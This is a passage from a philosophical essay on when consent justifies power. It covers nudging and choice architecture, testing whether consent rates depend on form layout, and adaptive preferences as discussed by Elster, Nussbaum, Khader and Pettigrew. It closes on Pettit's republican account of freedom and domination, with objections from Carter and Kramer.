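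In most cases, then, the control would have to come from outside. Schmidt suggests that governments could require stricter privacy defaults, add health warnings to packaging or threaten companies with regulation to make them change their practices. He thinks worries about domination are a reason for more public nudging, because it can restrain private nudging that nobody controls. The strength of this argument depends on the quality of the government.

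### What follows if no layout is neutral

Defenders of nudging often reply that choice architecture is inevitable, because some option has to come first on a list and something has to happen to people who don't answer. They argue that if every layout influences people, we may as well use one that helps them.

The argument is effective against a critic who demands no influence at all. If the cafeteria moves its apples back, their old position will also affect what people eat. Schmidt and Engelen also point out that where companies already design the choices, the alternative to a deliberate government nudge is often a deliberate nudge by a company.

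But the argument justifies much less than it may seem to. It is strongest for order, because some option must come first, but a designer can still randomize the order, as Google did on its Android screen. Defaults are easier to avoid. Since July 2025, for example, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains to choose whether to block AI crawlers. A surgeon can avoid one-sided framing by telling patients both how many people survive and how many die. Unequal effort is the hardest to justify, because a designer who can put "accept" on the first screen can nearly always put "refuse" beside it.

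Even when some influence is unavoidable, some ways of presenting the options are better than others. An employer who must choose a default for the pension scheme can ask what most staff would choose if they thought about it, how much a wrong default would harm the rest, and how easily they could correct it. Automatic enrolment may do well on all three questions. A preselected box that lets the employer sell its staff's personal data is also a default, but it would probably do badly.

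A company that profits from "yes" has a conflict of interest when it designs the form, much as a party to a lawsuit would if it were also the judge. Someone has to choose the layout, but that doesn't settle who it should be.

### Testing whether the consent rate survives

A reviewer can often measure how much of a consent rate is due to the form's layout. Suppose a company says that 90 per cent of its users agreed to let it sell their data. On its form, the "yes" box is already ticked, and refusing takes four extra screens. The reviewer randomly assigns new users to this form or one of three others, with these invented results.

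| Form | Users who agree |
|---|---|
| "Yes" ticked, four extra screens to refuse | 90% |
| "Yes" ticked, both answers on one screen | 70% |
| "No" ticked, both answers on one screen | 30% |
| Nothing ticked, both answers on one screen, users must answer | 40% |

Putting both answers on one screen lowers the agreement rate from 90 to 70 per cent, so the extra screens accounted for 20 points. Reversing the default then lowers it to 30 per cent. If we assume that nobody deliberately does the opposite of the default, 30 per cent of users say yes whichever box is ticked, 30 per cent say no, and 40 per cent leave the box as they find it. When users have to answer for themselves, 40 per cent agree, and the company should quote that figure.

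The test needs enough people to detect small effects. According to DellaVigna and Linos, the typical published nudge experiment had 484 people in each treatment group and could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 percentage points or more. The typical government trial had about 10,000 and could detect effects of 0.8 points. If a company tests two layouts on a few hundred users and finds no significant difference, the layout may still matter.

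The reviewer should also ask for the results of every layout the company has tried. Online companies constantly test designs against one another. If a company tried twenty forms and kept the one with the most agreement, its consent rate partly reflects how many forms it tried. Publication bias works the same way, since readers see only the successful studies.

A reviewer who can't run an experiment can look for a date when the company changed its default, as Shoptet did. A sudden jump in the consent rate at that point, with no other likely cause, suggests that users were following the default. She can also ask a sample of users what they agreed to, since people who don't know the setting exists can't have made a decision about it.

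If the rate stays near 90 per cent on every form, the layout is not why people agreed, but they may still have had poor options. The voter who had to choose between school budgets of 80 and 20 would probably have accepted 80 however the ballot looked.

If the rate falls to 40 per cent, some of the earlier agreements may still be valid. Someone who read the original form, understood it and wanted to say yes gave valid consent, even though the form was designed to get that answer. But the company can't tell which users did this and which left the box ticked without noticing it. It should ask everyone again using the fairer form, and stop selling the data of those who don't reply.

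## Checking how the preferences were formed

Even when the form is fair and the options are decent, the question remains of why people want what they choose. In one of Aesop's fables, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Suppose the vine's owner says that keeping the grapes does the fox no harm, because the fox doesn't want them. The owner is right about what the fox wants, but the fox stopped wanting the grapes because he could not have them.

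The fox in the fable of the sour grapes has an *adaptive preference*, meaning a preference shaped by limits on what a person can have. The social theorist Jon Elster made the fable the standard example. In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, he asks why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if people adjust those wants to what they can get.

### Adapting, planning and learning

In an earlier essay, *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982), Elster describes adaptation as an unconscious process that relieves the strain of wanting many things one can't have. He contrasts this with the deliberate character planning that Stoic and Buddhist writers recommend, in which a person sees why she is frustrated and sets out to change what she wants.

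Someone who misses a promotion may come to feel that the top job was never worth having. Or she may decide to make good use of the free time her present job leaves her. Elster thinks the first response, adaptation, usually makes people devalue what they can't have, often more than they need to, whereas the second, planning, helps them see more good in what they can have. But he admits that we can generally tell the two apart only by finding out how the preference arose.

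Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that adaptation can't be bad just because it is unconscious, since we form most harmless preferences, such as the desire to eat, without noticing. He proposes that a person fails to decide for herself when the explanation of her preference has to stay hidden from her. For example, if a cinema flashes pictures of ice cream too briefly for anyone to see, the audience will want ice cream and think they want it because it is nice. The fox is in the same position, because he can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he realises that he believes it only because they are out of reach. A planner is not in this position, because she can say exactly why she changed her preferences.

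Adaptation also differs from learning. Elster discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a farm labourer is reluctant to move to the city for higher wages. Suppose he moves and comes to prefer the city. Sending him back to the farm will restore his old preference if he has only got used to the city, but not if he has learned what city life is like. Elster gives more weight to the preferences of someone who has learned from trying both. If someone likes whichever place he is in, we can't use his preferences to decide where he should live.

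A change in what is available may also reorder a person's preferences among everything else. Elster suggests that if someone prefers x to y under one set of options and y to x under another, her preferences are probably not autonomous. He imagines a free civilian who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once imprisoned there, he might prefer being a guard even to being free. If he instead became indifferent between freedom and prison but still refused to be a guard, Elster would credit him with Stoic self-control.

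Lukes counts shaping what people want as a form of power. Elster agrees that rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but he doubts that this benefit explains the contentment. In his view, the subjects adapt because frustration is painful. A judge should therefore not assume that an option-setter planted a preference just because it suits them.

### When deprived people report that they are content

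Researchers meet the fox's problem when they ask very poor people how they are doing. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes Sen as writing that someone who is underfed, ill and without shelter may still be happy if she has learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". In a 2002 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, Sen compared how much illness people report in the United States and two Indian states, Kerala and Bihar. People reported the most illness in the United States and the least in Bihar, which had the poorest services of the three. Sen concluded that people's own reports are especially good evidence about sensations such as pain, but can badly mislead a government that uses them to assess health care.

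A villager in Bihar who says she is well has not agreed to live without a clinic, because nobody proposed that to her. Her answer is also poor evidence of what she would say if someone did, because she may never have seen what a good clinic can do.

Reports like hers can have causes other than adaptation. In *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, Onur and Velamuri (2018) compared survey answers with diagnostic tests on the same people. The answers substantially understated how common high blood pressure and lung disease were. But high blood pressure often has no symptoms, so some people may have failed to report it because they didn't know they had it, not because they had become resigned to it.

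Jyani, Prinja and colleagues (2023), in *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, looked for adaptation more directly. They asked 2,311 Indian adults to imagine ten years with a particular set of health problems and say how many years of perfect health would be just as good. Someone who answers "six" gives that state of health a value of 0.6. If poor people had learned to put up with illness, they should give up fewer years to avoid it. But while age and religion, among other characteristics, affected the answers, wealth and education did not. People who were already ill also rated the same problems worse than healthy people did, which is the opposite of what adaptation predicts. Judging an imagined illness is different from living with one, so the study doesn't refute Sen, but it is a good reason not to assume that poor people in general have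 adapted.

Satisfaction can even fall when people's prospects improve. Elster cites a study of American soldiers in which those with better chances of promotion were more frustrated with the promotion system. The sociologist Robert Merton thought the better chances had raised their hopes too high. Elster suggests that the soldiers may instead have stopped suppressing a desire for promotion that had once been hopeless.

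Elster applies the same idea to the Industrial Revolution. Suppose villagers rate their lives at 10 and think factory life would be a 5. After industry arrives, their wants grow, and they rate factory life at 7, the old village life at 4 and a richer factory life at 12. They have gone from 10 to 7, but they don't want to go back. Anyone who only adds up satisfaction has to recommend the village. Elster rejects this because he thinks people can gain enough autonomy to make up for being less content. If only satisfaction counted, a government could solve social problems with tranquillisers, and Pettit's prisoner who learns to like prison would have no grounds for complaint.

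A judge should not treat a high score on a satisfaction survey as agreement, or a fall in the score after a reform as a wish to undo the reform.

### Tests for a suspect preference

Elster's test depends on what caused a preference, and some harmless preferences fail it. Pettigrew recounts an example from Enoch in which a teenager longs to be a composer, discovers that she has little talent for music but a lot for philosophy, and comes to prefer philosophy. She has adapted to her limits, perhaps without noticing, but that is no reason to doubt her choice to enrol in a philosophy degree.

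The test also misses some troubling preferences. Suppose a woman knows that her country bars women from most jobs, and she trains herself to enjoy keeping house. Elster would call this character planning, and Colburn would find no hidden cause. Yet her contentment is no better a defence of the law than the fox's contentment is of the vine's owner.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2001) looks at what a preference is for. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, she defends a list of central human capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be, such as being healthy and taking part in politics. She accepts that many women have not wanted some of these things for themselves, but thinks that some existing preferences are a bad basis for policy. She wants people to be able to do the things on the list whether or not they choose to, so a woman who has the vote may still stay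 at home on election day.

The same preference can be admirable in one person and worrying in another, which is a difficulty for tests of this kind. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, uses Virginia Woolf's example of a self-sacrificing woman, the Angel in the House. The Angel takes the leg when there is chicken and sits in the draught when there is one. Pettigrew suspects that we would not object to these preferences in a man who had reached them by reflection, after a balanced upbringing in a fairly equal society. Because he and the Angel want the same things, what they want can't be our reason for trusting his preferences and doubting hers.

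Nussbaum could answer that her list includes practical reason, by which she means thinking critically about one's life, and that the Angel never had a chance to do so. That is plausible, but to check it we would have to learn how the Angel came to want what she wants.

The philosopher Serene Khader considers both what a preference is for and how it would be likely to change. According to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, if it formed in conditions that made flourishing difficult, and if the person might be persuaded to change it by examining it and living in better conditions. An adaptive preference need not be irrational or unconscious. This definition handles the teenager's case well, because the teenager can flourish as a philosopher.

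Khader's prediction causes trouble when a preference survives better conditions. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still preferred to be subordinate to men after receiving small loans meant to make them more independent. If nothing would change such a woman's mind, her preference isn't adaptive by Khader's definition, though oppression may have affected her more deeply than anyone. Khader could reply that a loan may not have improved the woman's conditions enough. Her example is a woman who suffers more violence at home because she is earning more. The reply is reasonable, but if a critic gives it every time a preference survives, no evidence could show that the critic is wrong.

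Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, returns to the causes of preferences but focuses on unjust causes. He holds that a choice is less than autonomous if it rests on a preference shaped by conditions that violated the person's rights. His main example is a woman who eats too little, and has come to value doing so, because her society makes life much harder for women who don't make this sacrifice. This fits with his view that a man who hires a bodyguard because of a thug still owes the fee, since the thug changed the man's situation rather than what he cares about.

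Pettigrew gives the counterexample of a gay man in a severely homophobic society who likes to solve his problems alone. He can't stop police intimidation by himself, so he reluctantly joins an activist group. Over time he comes to value working with others and would now choose it even if he could succeed alone. Injustice caused this preference, but it would be odd to doubt his consent when he signs up for the next campaign.

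### Pettigrew's test of room and resources

In his September 2026 post for the Blog of the APA, Pettigrew himself answers that what matters is exactly how the unjust pressure produced the preference. He tests the idea by considering three people.

In the first case, a host offers a guest an ornament because she always wants other people to have what they would like. She came to want this because her society, or a bullying family, punished her whenever she sought anything for herself. The preference is really hers, since it fits the rest of her behaviour and she endorses it on reflection. There is also nothing wrong with generosity. Pettigrew still thinks the guest does something wrong if he takes the ornament, though taking it without an offer would be worse and threatening her would be much worse.

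The second person has an illness that will leave her unable to work. An experimental operation could cure her or kill her. She agrees to have it because films, schools, politicians and her parents have all taught her that only a productive life has value. Pettigrew thinks that her consent may also not be fully effective and that a surgeon who goes ahead will not have acted well.

The third, Holt, has never wanted children. Society penalises childless people, Holt's partner adds to the pressure, and Holt agrees to have a child just to avoid the penalties. But raising the child changes how Holt sees parenting. Games that once seemed dull now seem to build a bond, and correcting the child no longer seems authoritarian, because it helps the child find out who they want to be. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew thinks this consent is fully effective. He compares Holt with M., a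 character in the philosopher Iris Murdoch's work. M. at first finds her daughter-in-law undignified and noisy but, after thinking about her for a long time, finds her spontaneous and cheerful. Both Holt and M. changed by paying attention to the other person.

The owner of the ornament, by contrast, changed to protect herself. Somebody who only pretends to be selfless may slip up and suffer for it, so sincerity is safer. The threat of punishment left her little freedom to decide what to want. The patient had more freedom but lacked the resources to use it, because she had no access to other ways of thinking about a life without work. Holt's society forced Holt into long contact with a child but let Holt decide what to make of it. The same explanation covers the activist, who came to value collective work by doing it.

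Pettigrew's longer paper with the same title, which *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* accepted in May 2026, sorts a wider range of mechanisms in this way.

Attention can be hard to tell from resignation. Holt can't send the child back and M. can't undo her son's marriage, so both have a strong motive to see the good in what they are stuck with. Elster thinks this kind of strain produces adaptation. His test for learning would be to take the child away and see whether Holt still valued being a parent, which nobody could do.

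A cult that kept a recruit among its members for a year might similarly claim it had only given him time to pay attention. Pettigrew could reply that the cult cut him off from other ways of thinking. But a society that stigmatises childless people may not have offered Holt many other views of parenthood either. Whether Holt had enough resources is a matter of degree, and Pettigrew's post gives no measure of it.

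Pettigrew also sets aside the question of why the pressure has to be strong, social and unjust. This matters because of a worry he raised about Enoch's test in 2024. He imagined a society that gives women caring roles and men roles that reward self-interest, and raises everyone to want the role they will get. Whether this society is unjust depends partly on whether people's preferences for their roles are adaptive in the bad way, but on Enoch's test, that depends on whether the society is unjust. Pettigrew's later argument also starts from unjust pressure, so it is circular in the same way unless we can recognise the injustice by some other sign, such as the punishments that the owner of the ornament suffered.

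It is also unclear what the other party has to know or do. The guest may not know how his host grew up, and it would then be harsh to blame him for accepting the ornament. If he does know, he can refuse it with little harm to her, but a surgeon who refuses to operate leaves the patient with the illness she fears.

### Objections to discounting what people want

Calling people's preferences adaptive can become a way to justify overruling them for their own supposed good. Pettigrew describes Enoch as holding that the usual rule against interfering with people's choices does not fully protect choices based on such preferences. The stronger party could also use the label, as an employer might to dismiss its workers' demands as something their union had taught them to want.

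Nussbaum replies that she wants governments to open options to people without making anyone take them. Khader thinks outsiders should start with only a vague idea of flourishing and work out the aim and the method with the people concerned. She admits that this leaves hard cases in which someone really doesn't want to flourish. Ann Cudd, who reviewed her book, suggests considering how such preferences harm others by reinforcing oppression. But protecting other people is a different reason for interfering and needs its own evidence.

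The danger is smaller if judges treat doubts about a "yes" and doubts about a "no" differently. A judge who discounts a woman's agreement stops the other party from relying on it, but doesn't entitle anybody to do something to her that she has refused. Even so, a patient who can't have the operation she asked for has lost something she wanted. The more a person would lose if a judge set her agreement aside, the stronger the evidence against her preference should be.

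Another complaint is that the label insults people who know what they are doing. Khader (2017), in *Transnational Feminisms, Nonideal Theory*, reports the criticism that Western feminists see women elsewhere only as victims or "dupes of patriarchy". In *Bargaining with Patriarchy*, the sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti describes women as strategists who work within the rules they face to gain security and improve their options. One of Khader's examples is a woman who risks HIV by having unprotected sex with her husband because she could lose her income and physical safety if she angers him. An outsider might wrongly conclude that she doesn't value her health.

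To tell shrewd bargaining from an adaptive preference, a judge can ask what the person would want if they could refuse without losing anything. Pettigrew gives the example of a gay man whose religious community would expel him for having a relationship with a man. If he chooses a relationship with a woman to stay in the community, he has weighed that relationship and his community together against a relationship with a man and expulsion. His preference is adaptive only if he would still rather be with a woman when he could keep his community either way.

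The woman who risks HIV would presumably choose protection if she could safely ask for it. So she has no adaptive preference, but that doesn't excuse her husband. Her choice, like that of the voter with the school budget, shows only how she ranks the available options, and she still has a complaint against him for making refusal dangerous.

Some critics also point out that all preferences have outside causes. Pettigrew adds that even the most privileged people adapt to limited options, so nobody can sensibly discount every adaptive preference. But some causes give less reason for distrust than others. A child may love the piano because her parents happened to own one. If she can learn this and still love it, could have quit without punishment, and has heard other instruments, Colburn and Pettigrew would both have reason to trust her preference. The objection is stronger against anyone who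 expects a sharp line between autonomous preferences and the rest. Elster lists many ways people fail to be autonomous but says he can't define autonomy.

### Widening the options and asking again

A judge can often learn more about a doubtful preference by changing the person's options than by trying to infer her thoughts. Elster points out that if someone wants a thing, is free to have it, and knows she is free not to have it, a lack of alternatives can't explain why she wants it.

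Suppose women in a village tell a charity that they are happy for their husbands to control the family's money. The charity could offer each woman a private bank account for six months, without telling anyone who accepted. If most of them use the accounts and want to keep them, their earlier answers were a poor guide to what they wanted. If they try the accounts and then close them, the charity has better reason to believe those answers. It could also ask again some time after the trial ends. On Elster's view, a woman who learned something from having the account will still want it after losing it, whereas one who merely got used to it may not.

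Elster thinks that letting people try alternatives without commitment would make their preferences better informed, but he warns that too much of it would leave people with less character. Someone who spent every second year of childhood in the countryside would know both ways of life but wouldn't belong to either. This is a reason to keep trials short and voluntary.

Nobody can try out a risky operation or having a child before deciding, but the judge can supply some of the resources that Pettigrew thinks are missing. The patient could talk to people with her illness who don't work but value their lives. If she still wants the operation after that, the surgeon has much better grounds for going ahead. Talking to others would help the owner of the ornament less, because she has learned that wanting things for herself gets her punished. Somebody has to remove the threat of punishment before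 asking her what she wants, and she may need time to believe that it has gone.

A judge who can't widen the options can still limit the agreement. She can restrict it to a single act rather than a lasting arrangement, allow the person to withdraw, and set a date for asking again. Similarly, the guest who admires the ornament could ask to borrow it for a month. Such limits are especially useful when the stronger party keeps influencing what people want, as a company may do through its recommender system.

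## Asking what power remains after the agreement

Suppose a woman takes a job that passes every test so far. She had other good offers, nobody hid the terms, and she has wanted this kind of work since she was a student. Her contract lets her employer dismiss her at any time, for any reason, though he is kind and has never dismissed anybody unfairly. Her consent permits him to set her work, but it also leaves him with power over her for as long as she has the job.

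In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) compares employers like him to the kindly slave master of ancient Rome. Roman republicans held that even an indulgent master dominated his slave, because the slave could do as he liked only while his master was willing. Pettit calls his view of freedom "republican" after the tradition that runs from Rome to the American and French revolutions.

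### The prisoner and the doorkeeper

Pettit reaches his view by criticising two others. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that a person is free if nothing stops him from doing what he wants. In *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, Pettit (2009) recalls Hobbes's dispute with John Bramhall, a bishop, about a man deciding whether to play tennis. Unknown to the man, someone has shut the door of the court. Hobbes said the shut door does not hinder the man until he wants to play.

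The twentieth-century philosopher Isaiah Berlin objected that Hobbes's view makes freedom too easy to get. Suppose a prisoner wants to leave and can't. On Hobbes's view he is unfree. If he then trains himself to want to stay, nothing stops him from doing what he wants, so he has become free. But he is still locked in, and only his attitude has changed. Berlin concluded that a free choice requires every option to be open, including those the person doesn't want. Pettit calls this the self-adaptation argument.

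Pettit then uses the same kind of reasoning against Berlin. Suppose a doorkeeper dislikes a visitor and keeps one door shut. The visitor flatters him until he opens it. Every door is now open, so on Berlin's view the visitor has become free. Pettit thinks it absurd that anyone could liberate himself by "toadying and fawning and placating". The doorkeeper can still shut the door whenever his mood changes, so the visitor has to keep him happy. Pettit concludes from this self-ingratiation argument that freedom requires both that the doors are open and that nobody has unchecked power to close them.

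| View of freedom | The prisoner who comes to like prison | The visitor who wins over the doorkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes: the door you want is open | Free | Free |
| Berlin: every door is open | Unfree | Free |
| Pettit: every door is open and nobody can close one at will | Unfree | Unfree |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), some philosophers accept that people can become freer by wanting less. They then have to say that a perfectly contented slave is free.

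The prisoner's case also suggests why consent may fail to justify a power. If he likes his cell and gladly agrees to stay another night, a guard may do nothing wrong by letting him sleep there, but his agreement doesn't justify locking him in.

### Why consent to an option does not justify the power behind it

The thesis that consent to one of a set of options can't by itself justify the option-setter's power rests on the following argument.

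1. A person's consent permits only the acts it covers.
2. The option-setter's power determines which acts come up for her consent.
3. So her consent to one of those acts presupposes that power.
4. Consent to one of the acts on offer does not cover the power to decide what is on offer.
5. So her consent cannot be what justifies the power.

The voter who accepted a school budget of $80 million permits the board to spend that much, but she hasn't consented to its earlier decision to keep a $50 million budget off the ballot, which it never asked her about.

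The third step is not enough without the fourth, because people can approve of things that have already happened. If a man borrows his neighbour's ladder without asking, she may tell him afterwards that she doesn't mind. Her approval presupposes that he took the ladder, but it still excuses him because she is approving of the borrowing itself. If she had only agreed to let him return it on Tuesday instead of Monday, she would not have excused him for taking it.

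When people can't easily leave, the fact that they keep choosing from a list of options is poor evidence that they tacitly accept another's right to write it. David Hume made this point about a man carried onto a ship in his sleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. A regular customer at a restaurant does seem to accept that the owner decides the menu, but he doesn't need her consent for that. He may cook what he likes in his own kitchen, and he has little power over her because she can eat elsewhere.

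### When people choose who sets their options

The strongest reply to the argument is that people often consent to someone else setting their options as well. A home buyer may hire an agent to pick three houses out of two hundred for her to visit. A patient may choose a doctor partly because she trusts him to decide which treatments are worth discussing. The buyer can't complain merely because the agent left out 197 houses, since she hired him to narrow the list.

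The reply is correct about the agent and the doctor. It doesn't refute the argument, because the buyer authorises the agent by hiring him, not by later buying one of his three houses. But it shows that consent can justify a power to set options, provided the person consented to that power.

However, the patient also chose her doctor from a set of options. Suppose she chose him from the five doctors her insurer covers. Her employer chose the insurer, and the state decides who may practise medicine. If her choice of doctor justifies his power over her treatments, we can ask what justifies the insurer's power over her choice of doctor. She may have accepted the insurer when she took the job, but then we can ask who decided which jobs and insurers she could choose from.

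If every power to set options needed the consent of the people choosing among them, the chain of consents would go on forever, go round in a circle or end at a power nobody had consented to. Nobody has given infinitely many consents. A circle is possible, as when voters elect a legislature that decides who may vote, but it leaves out the people the legislature excluded. So at some point something other than consent has to justify the power, or at least make it weak enough to need little justification.

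People can still authorise agents on this view. Denying that would be as hard to accept as Enoch's example of a world in which background injustice voids almost every agreement. But the buyer's consent is not enough by itself to authorise her agent. It seems sufficient partly because the agent has so little power over her once she has given it.

The buyer's ability to leave is one limit on the agent's power. If she can easily dismiss him and search the listings herself, he can't do much to her by showing her bad houses. A right to leave protects people less when leaving would cause them hardship. A foreign worker whose visa depends on her employer is free to resign, but she may then have to leave the country. A judge should therefore compare the person's fallback before she agreed with her fallback now. If it has become much worse, the agreement has made her more dependent.

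Being able to take back power is slightly different from being able to leave. A patient may want to keep her doctor but ask him to explain every treatment from now on, including those he thinks are useless. The person in Schmidt's example who gave away the key to the sweet cupboard could get it back without ending the relationship. Being able to take back power works best when the person can see how the other party is using it. A patient who doesn't know that her doctor has stopped mentioning expensive treatments has no reason to ask about them.

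Rivals also help, as in the setter model, where a competing proposal lowered the budget from 80 to 50. But they must differ on the terms that matter. If all five doctors work for one hospital group that forbids them to discuss a certain drug, switching doctors doesn't help the patient on that point.

Exit, revocation and rivals do much less to check the state's power to license doctors. A patient can't take back that power on her own, and moving abroad is a lot to ask of her. The best remaining check is a procedure that lets her contest how officials use the power, such as appealing to a court or campaigning for a change in the law. Pettit's *On Rainer Forst's Kantian Republicanism* describes the philosopher Rainer Forst as thinking that justice basically requires a democratic arrangement in which each person can seek justification.

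A state strong enough to protect people from one another is also strong enough to dominate them, so Pettit argues that the people must control the state. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) objects that people powerful enough to resist the government must also be powerful enough to dominate any one individual. The regress of consent seems to have become a regress of power, in which each group that protects people from domination could also dominate them.

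Lovett and Pettit reply to Simpson in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they hold that people who could gang up on someone dominate her only if they know of one another's intentions and have an obvious plan for acting together. The encyclopedia describes this reply as somewhat ad hoc and notes that very large groups may still meet the conditions.

Simpson's objection is serious for someone who thinks a just state can free people completely from domination. It matters less to a judge who wants to know where to stop asking about consent. She needs to find a level at which people can take a complaint to someone who is independent of the option-setter and can change the result. If the patient can force the insurer to cover a sixth doctor by appealing to an independent panel, the judge does not have to trace the insurer's authority back to the constitution.

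Pettit proposes the eyeball test to decide whether such checks are good enough. People pass it, and are free, if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference arising from the others' power to interfere. Because the test depends on whether there is good reason for fear or deference, an employee's own boldness or timidity doesn't settle the matter. If her boss could ruin her, she is dominated even if she boldly insults him. If nobody could punish her for speaking up, she is not dominated, even if she is too timid to do it.

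### Contracts of permanent servitude

People can take back the powers they give the agent and the doctor. Now suppose a healthy, well-educated woman of 25 signs a contract to obey someone for the rest of her life in return for a million pounds, which she gives to her sister. She has plenty of other ways to live and has thought about the decision for years. The argument about option sets doesn't settle her case, because she consented to the standing power itself.

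In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave a reason not to enforce a contract in which a person sells herself into slavery, even if she is competent when she signs it. He argued that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free". In his view, we normally leave people's choices alone out of respect for their liberty, but she gives up all use of her liberty after that single act, so respect for liberty is no longer a reason to uphold the contract.

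Nozick took the opposite view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He believed that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery, and added that people may choose some things for themselves that nobody else may choose for them. Someone who agrees with him can say that if the woman owns her life, she may give it away, and that a state which refuses to enforce her contract claims to know better than she does what her freedom is for.

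Mill's argument is incomplete, because people often use their liberty in ways that reduce it later. A patient who agrees to an amputation can't reverse it afterwards, yet most people think she may agree to it. Unlike the contract, though, the amputation doesn't give anybody the power to override her later refusals. Suppose the woman who signed the contract wants to leave when she is 35, and the owner replies that she consented. If she had consented to an operation and changed her mind on the way to the theatre, the surgeon would have to stop. The owner is claiming permission to do things to her while she is refusing them, which is much more than consent usually gives.

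A defender of the contract could compare her to a borrower, who must repay a loan even if he regrets taking it. But a borrower is free of the lender once he has repaid it. A court could likewise free the woman and order her to return some of the money. Mill doubted that any contract, except perhaps one about money, should leave people no way out. He also reported the view of Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian philosopher and statesman, that contracts for personal service should bind people only for a limited time.

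Refusing to enforce the contract probably costs the woman a million pounds. She can still serve one person all her life by choosing to stay each day, but nobody is likely to pay that much for service she could end next week. If her sister needed the money for an operation, the woman would be agreeing out of need, like the mother of the sick child. Since she has no such need, the refusal only deprives her of a high price for a power that no one should hold over her against her will.

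Even a person's fully informed consent to a standing power does not justify it forever. It matters more whether she can still end the power when she no longer consents to it.

### Whether an offer can be an exercise of power

The employer in the opening example got his power over the woman by offering her a job. Pettit and Garnett disagree about whether making an offer can itself be a way of exercising power over someone.

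For Pettit, attaching a penalty to an option replaces it with a worse one. If a thug threatens to beat a man unless he sells his kidney, the man can no longer keep it without being beaten. An offer of money leaves the original option in place and adds another, so it doesn't interfere with a person who can refuse it. An offer he couldn't refuse would reduce his freedom in the same way as a penalty, however welcome it was.

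Garnett thinks Pettit's account of interference overlooks some victims. If a refusable offer is never interference, then the power to make such offers is not a power to interfere, and being vulnerable to them does not make someone dominated. Garnett's own conditions for subjection count the starving kidney seller as serving the buyer's will. Garnett suggests that Pettit could avoid the problem by replacing his account of interference with subjection to another's will.

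Pettit can partly answer him, because on Pettit's view poverty and employers' bargaining advantages expose people to domination. The kidney seller's landlord may be able to evict him illegally, knowing that he can't afford a lawyer. But this reply doesn't cover someone whose only power is to make an offer or withhold it. Suppose the buyer is the only person who will ever pay the seller for anything, and she can change her terms every day. He would have to laugh at her jokes and agree with her opinions, just as the visitor had to please the doorkeeper. If the self-ingratiation argument shows that the doorkeeper dominates the visitor, it seems to show that the buyer dominates the seller too.

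On Garnett's account, the answer changes when there are many buyers. The seller may still have to sell his kidney to somebody, but no one buyer controls whether he eats. It seems to follow that a particular buyer doesn't subject him to her will, and he has less reason to flatter her. He is still desperately poor, which gives other people a reason to help him.

Pettit's distinction also runs into the baseline problem when people have come to depend on an offer. The donor who threatens to stop supporting a college is withholding a reward if the baseline is no support, but imposing a penalty if the baseline is continued support. Pettit would count only the penalty as interference.

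### Whether power matters if nobody uses it

The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer doubt that we need Pettit's idea of freedom. They defend a version of Berlin's view, on which people are unfree to the extent that others prevent them from acting. They agree that a kind master's slave is usually less free than other people, but they think the master's unused power reduces the slave's freedom only by making it likely that the master would stop the slave from doing certain things if the slave tried.

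In *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, Kramer (2010) measures freedom by the combinations of things a person can do together or one after another, rather than by just counting the options open to them. Suppose a doorkeeper controls the doors to two rooms and admits only people who flatter him. If he didn't control the doors, a visitor could flatter him or not, enter the first room or not, and enter the second or not, which makes eight combinations. Under his control, the visitor has only five combinations, four in which he flatters the doorkeeper and one in which he doesn't and must stay out of both rooms.

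Flattery may open both doors, but it does not restore the visitor's option of entering with his dignity intact. This greatly weakens the self-ingratiation argument, because Carter and Kramer can agree with Pettit that toadying does not make someone completely free, without referring to unexercised power.

In *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, Carter and Shnayderman (2018) use probability to address the remaining case, a doorkeeper who is kind by nature and lets in everyone, rude or polite. They explain that each possible interference reduces a person's freedom in proportion to how likely it would be if she tried to act. A kind doorkeeper may have a bad day or hand over to a nastier colleague. Visitors are less free if such things are likely, but if they are extremely unlikely, visitors have little to fear and are almost completely free.

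Pettit answers that a low probability isn't enough if it depends on the stronger party's goodwill. Suppose a doorkeeper would shut the door 1 per cent of the time when he is friendly and 90 per cent of the time when he is hostile. If he is equally likely to be in either mood, a visitor has a 45.5 per cent chance of finding it shut. If he becomes friendly 99 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 2 per cent, but only because of his goodwill. For Pettit, the 90 per cent figure has to come down, for example through a rule that stops the doorkeeper from closing the door even when he wants to.

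As Goldwater notes, Carter and Kramer concede that their account makes the slave's exposure to interference a matter of likelihood. Pettit sees this as a defect because he thinks a slave is unfree whatever his master is like. An unused power may also change how other people treat the person subject to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that in a society that lets husbands overrule their wives, a kind husband's power may affect whether employers offer his wife a job.

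Carter and Kramer could count the lost job as a lost option, so this example doesn't decide the matter. They also have a powerful objection to Pettit. If the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, nobody is free to do anything, since a stranger could stab you as you walk down the street. Pettit replies that the stranger could not do so with impunity. Carter and Shnayderman answer that some group might one day seize the state and then interfere with everyone as it liked. The Stanford Encyclopedia asks whether a 70 per cent chance of prosecution would be enough to rule out impunity, and why stabbing victims should count as free even if the police catch every attacker.

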